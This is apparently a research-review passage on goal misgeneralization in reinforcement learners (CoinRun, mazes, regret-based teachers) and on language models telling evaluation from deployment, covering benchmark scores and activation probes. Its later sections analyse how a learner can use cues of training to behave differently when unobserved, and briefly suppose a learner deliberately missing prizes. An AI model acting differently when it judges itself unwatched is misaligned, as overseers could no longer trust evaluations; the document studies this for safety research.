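The best-known case of a learner keeping a habit after its source is gone comes from CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is for collecting a coin, which is always at the far right even though the obstacles vary from level to level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained learners on these levels and then placed the coin at random. The learners still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

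In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the learner got the coin in 59% of levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. Langosco and colleagues tested learners on levels with an end wall they could pass through. The learners kept going right in all 114 cases where they reached the wall, which suggests they had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. This is prior fitting to a fixed generator. Nothing in the experiment reacted to the learner or gave it a reason to represent a designer.

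Learners pursued the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a learner to find them anywhere. Learners needed more variety in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues put the goal in a region around the upper right corner, learners kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

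Later work found that 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of levels in which following the habit and pursuing the goal lead to different behavior. With domain randomization, learners in two of three grid games needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. Their explanation is that if scores run from 0 to 1 and the share is α, the habit costs at most α in average training score. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore leave the habit in place whenever

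$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

At a share of 1%, dropping the habit gains the learner no more than 0.01.

A regret-seeking teacher can remove habits that would otherwise persist after training. The learner's regret is high on exactly the levels where the habit fails, so the teacher presents more of them, and the habit lowers the learner's score more often. In a game where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested worked even when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1% of the generator's levels. However, the teacher cannot replay a level that the generator never produces. In the most complex game, one method did worse than domain randomization when it estimated the best possible score from the learner's own past results.

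### When the teacher's absence is a clue

Using a teacher only during training also makes signs of the teacher informative, because they separate training from use. Suppose half the teacher's mazes have an unusually long corridor, compared with 5% of the mazes in use. A learner that considers both situations equally likely and meets such a corridor should conclude that it is in training with probability

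$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 91\%$$

If the same teacher also chose the tasks in use, the corridor would leave the probability at 50%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) similarly argues that if tasks have the same distribution in evaluation and deployment, cues in the tasks should prompt thoughts of being evaluated about equally often in both, so the evaluations still represent deployment.

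If a learner trains only on the teacher's tasks, training doesn't reward it for detecting when the teacher is absent. Mixing in reference tasks changes this, because a learner that can tell the two kinds of task apart can learn a separate behavior for each.

Language models can already distinguish evaluation from deployment, which is a related task. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. For each model, they chose up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a real need or tested the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. They measured how often a random evaluation transcript would score higher than a random deployment transcript, where guessing gives 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude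 Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best.

The models were responding partly to which model had written a transcript. In a separate test with six models as judges, the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores for deployment transcripts, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most typical of deployment. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models detect without being prompted. Their deployment transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's real traffic.

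Other measurements do not depend on asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, simple classifiers could use internal activations to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentioned being tested in evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The report cautions that a model may be aware of an evaluation without mentioning it.

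None of these studies tested whether models can distinguish a teacher's tasks from tasks chosen without a teacher. Evaluations differ from ordinary use in wording, format and purpose, while a curriculum might differ from the reference distribution only in how often each kind of task appears. That difference may be harder to detect from a single task.

### A final phase on reference tasks

Developers could end training with a phase in which the learner sees only reference tasks. In the two-box game, opening the left box would then earn 0.3 per task and opening the right box 0.7, so further training would favor the right box. But a firm habit changes slowly, because the learner seldom tries anything else. If it opens the left box with probability p, the average update under a standard method is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

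The phase also corrects only habits that lower the learner's score on its tasks. If the reference distribution contains no glass boxes, a learner that deliberately misses visible prizes will lose no points for it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Brown and Young trained learners to reach an object of one color and shape in a maze, then trained 96 of them to reach a second object, with 3 million steps for each stage. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each learner reached first. After the second stage, learners still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked.

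Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target c. If all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect each other, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\, \phi$$

where w lists the feature values and φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the rest. Suppose c is 1 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. A red diamond is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to "red" and "diamond". The learner ends with 0.5 for "cross" and 0.25 for "diamond", and prefers a blue cross to a blue diamond although it trained on diamonds last.

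The full model also allows for features that are easier to learn or that the learner confuses. It correctly predicted which of two objects a learner would prefer in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage was right in 77%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87%. Each learner came from a single training run with one type of network, so these results may not carry over to larger systems.

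The first object was usually absent from the second stage, so learners had no reason to avoid it. In Brown and Young's model, training lowers the value of an object's distinctive features if that object appears as an unrewarded alternative. A final phase should therefore include tasks where the teacher's habits differ from the intended behavior, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results suggest that a small share of such tasks may not be enough. Adding more of them than the reference distribution contains would mean choosing tasks again, which creates a new bias for the learner to fit.

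No experiment appears to have tested a final phase as a remedy for modeling a teacher. Developers could test this by training two learners with the same teacher, giving only one the final phase, and then bringing back signs of the teacher. If that learner's old habits return only when those signs do, the final phase has taught it when to use the habits but hasn't removed them.

### Giving up adaptive training after deployment

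A learner used without its teacher cannot get new tasks tailored to its failures. Suppose the prize used to be in the left-hand box 30% of the time but is later there 60% of the time. A learner with fixed weights that always opens the right-hand box then scores 0.4, while always opening the left-hand box would score 0.6. A learner with memory might notice the change and adapt, but only if its training has prepared it to.

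Developers could continue training on ordinary tasks from use, without a teacher. This should correct common failures, but rare ones have little effect on the average score. In the game with the cheese, learners trained with domain randomization dropped the wrong habit only when about 10% of levels exposed it, compared with 1% or less under regret-based teaching. If the same holds after deployment, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not study, a failure would have to be about ten times as common for ordinary training to correct it as it would with a regret-based teacher.

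The alternative is to periodically take the system out of use and retrain it with a teacher. Each round would again reward the system for modeling that teacher. If the teacher picks tasks based on failures recorded during use, the system's behavior in use also affects its later training tasks, and the teacher is no longer confined to training.
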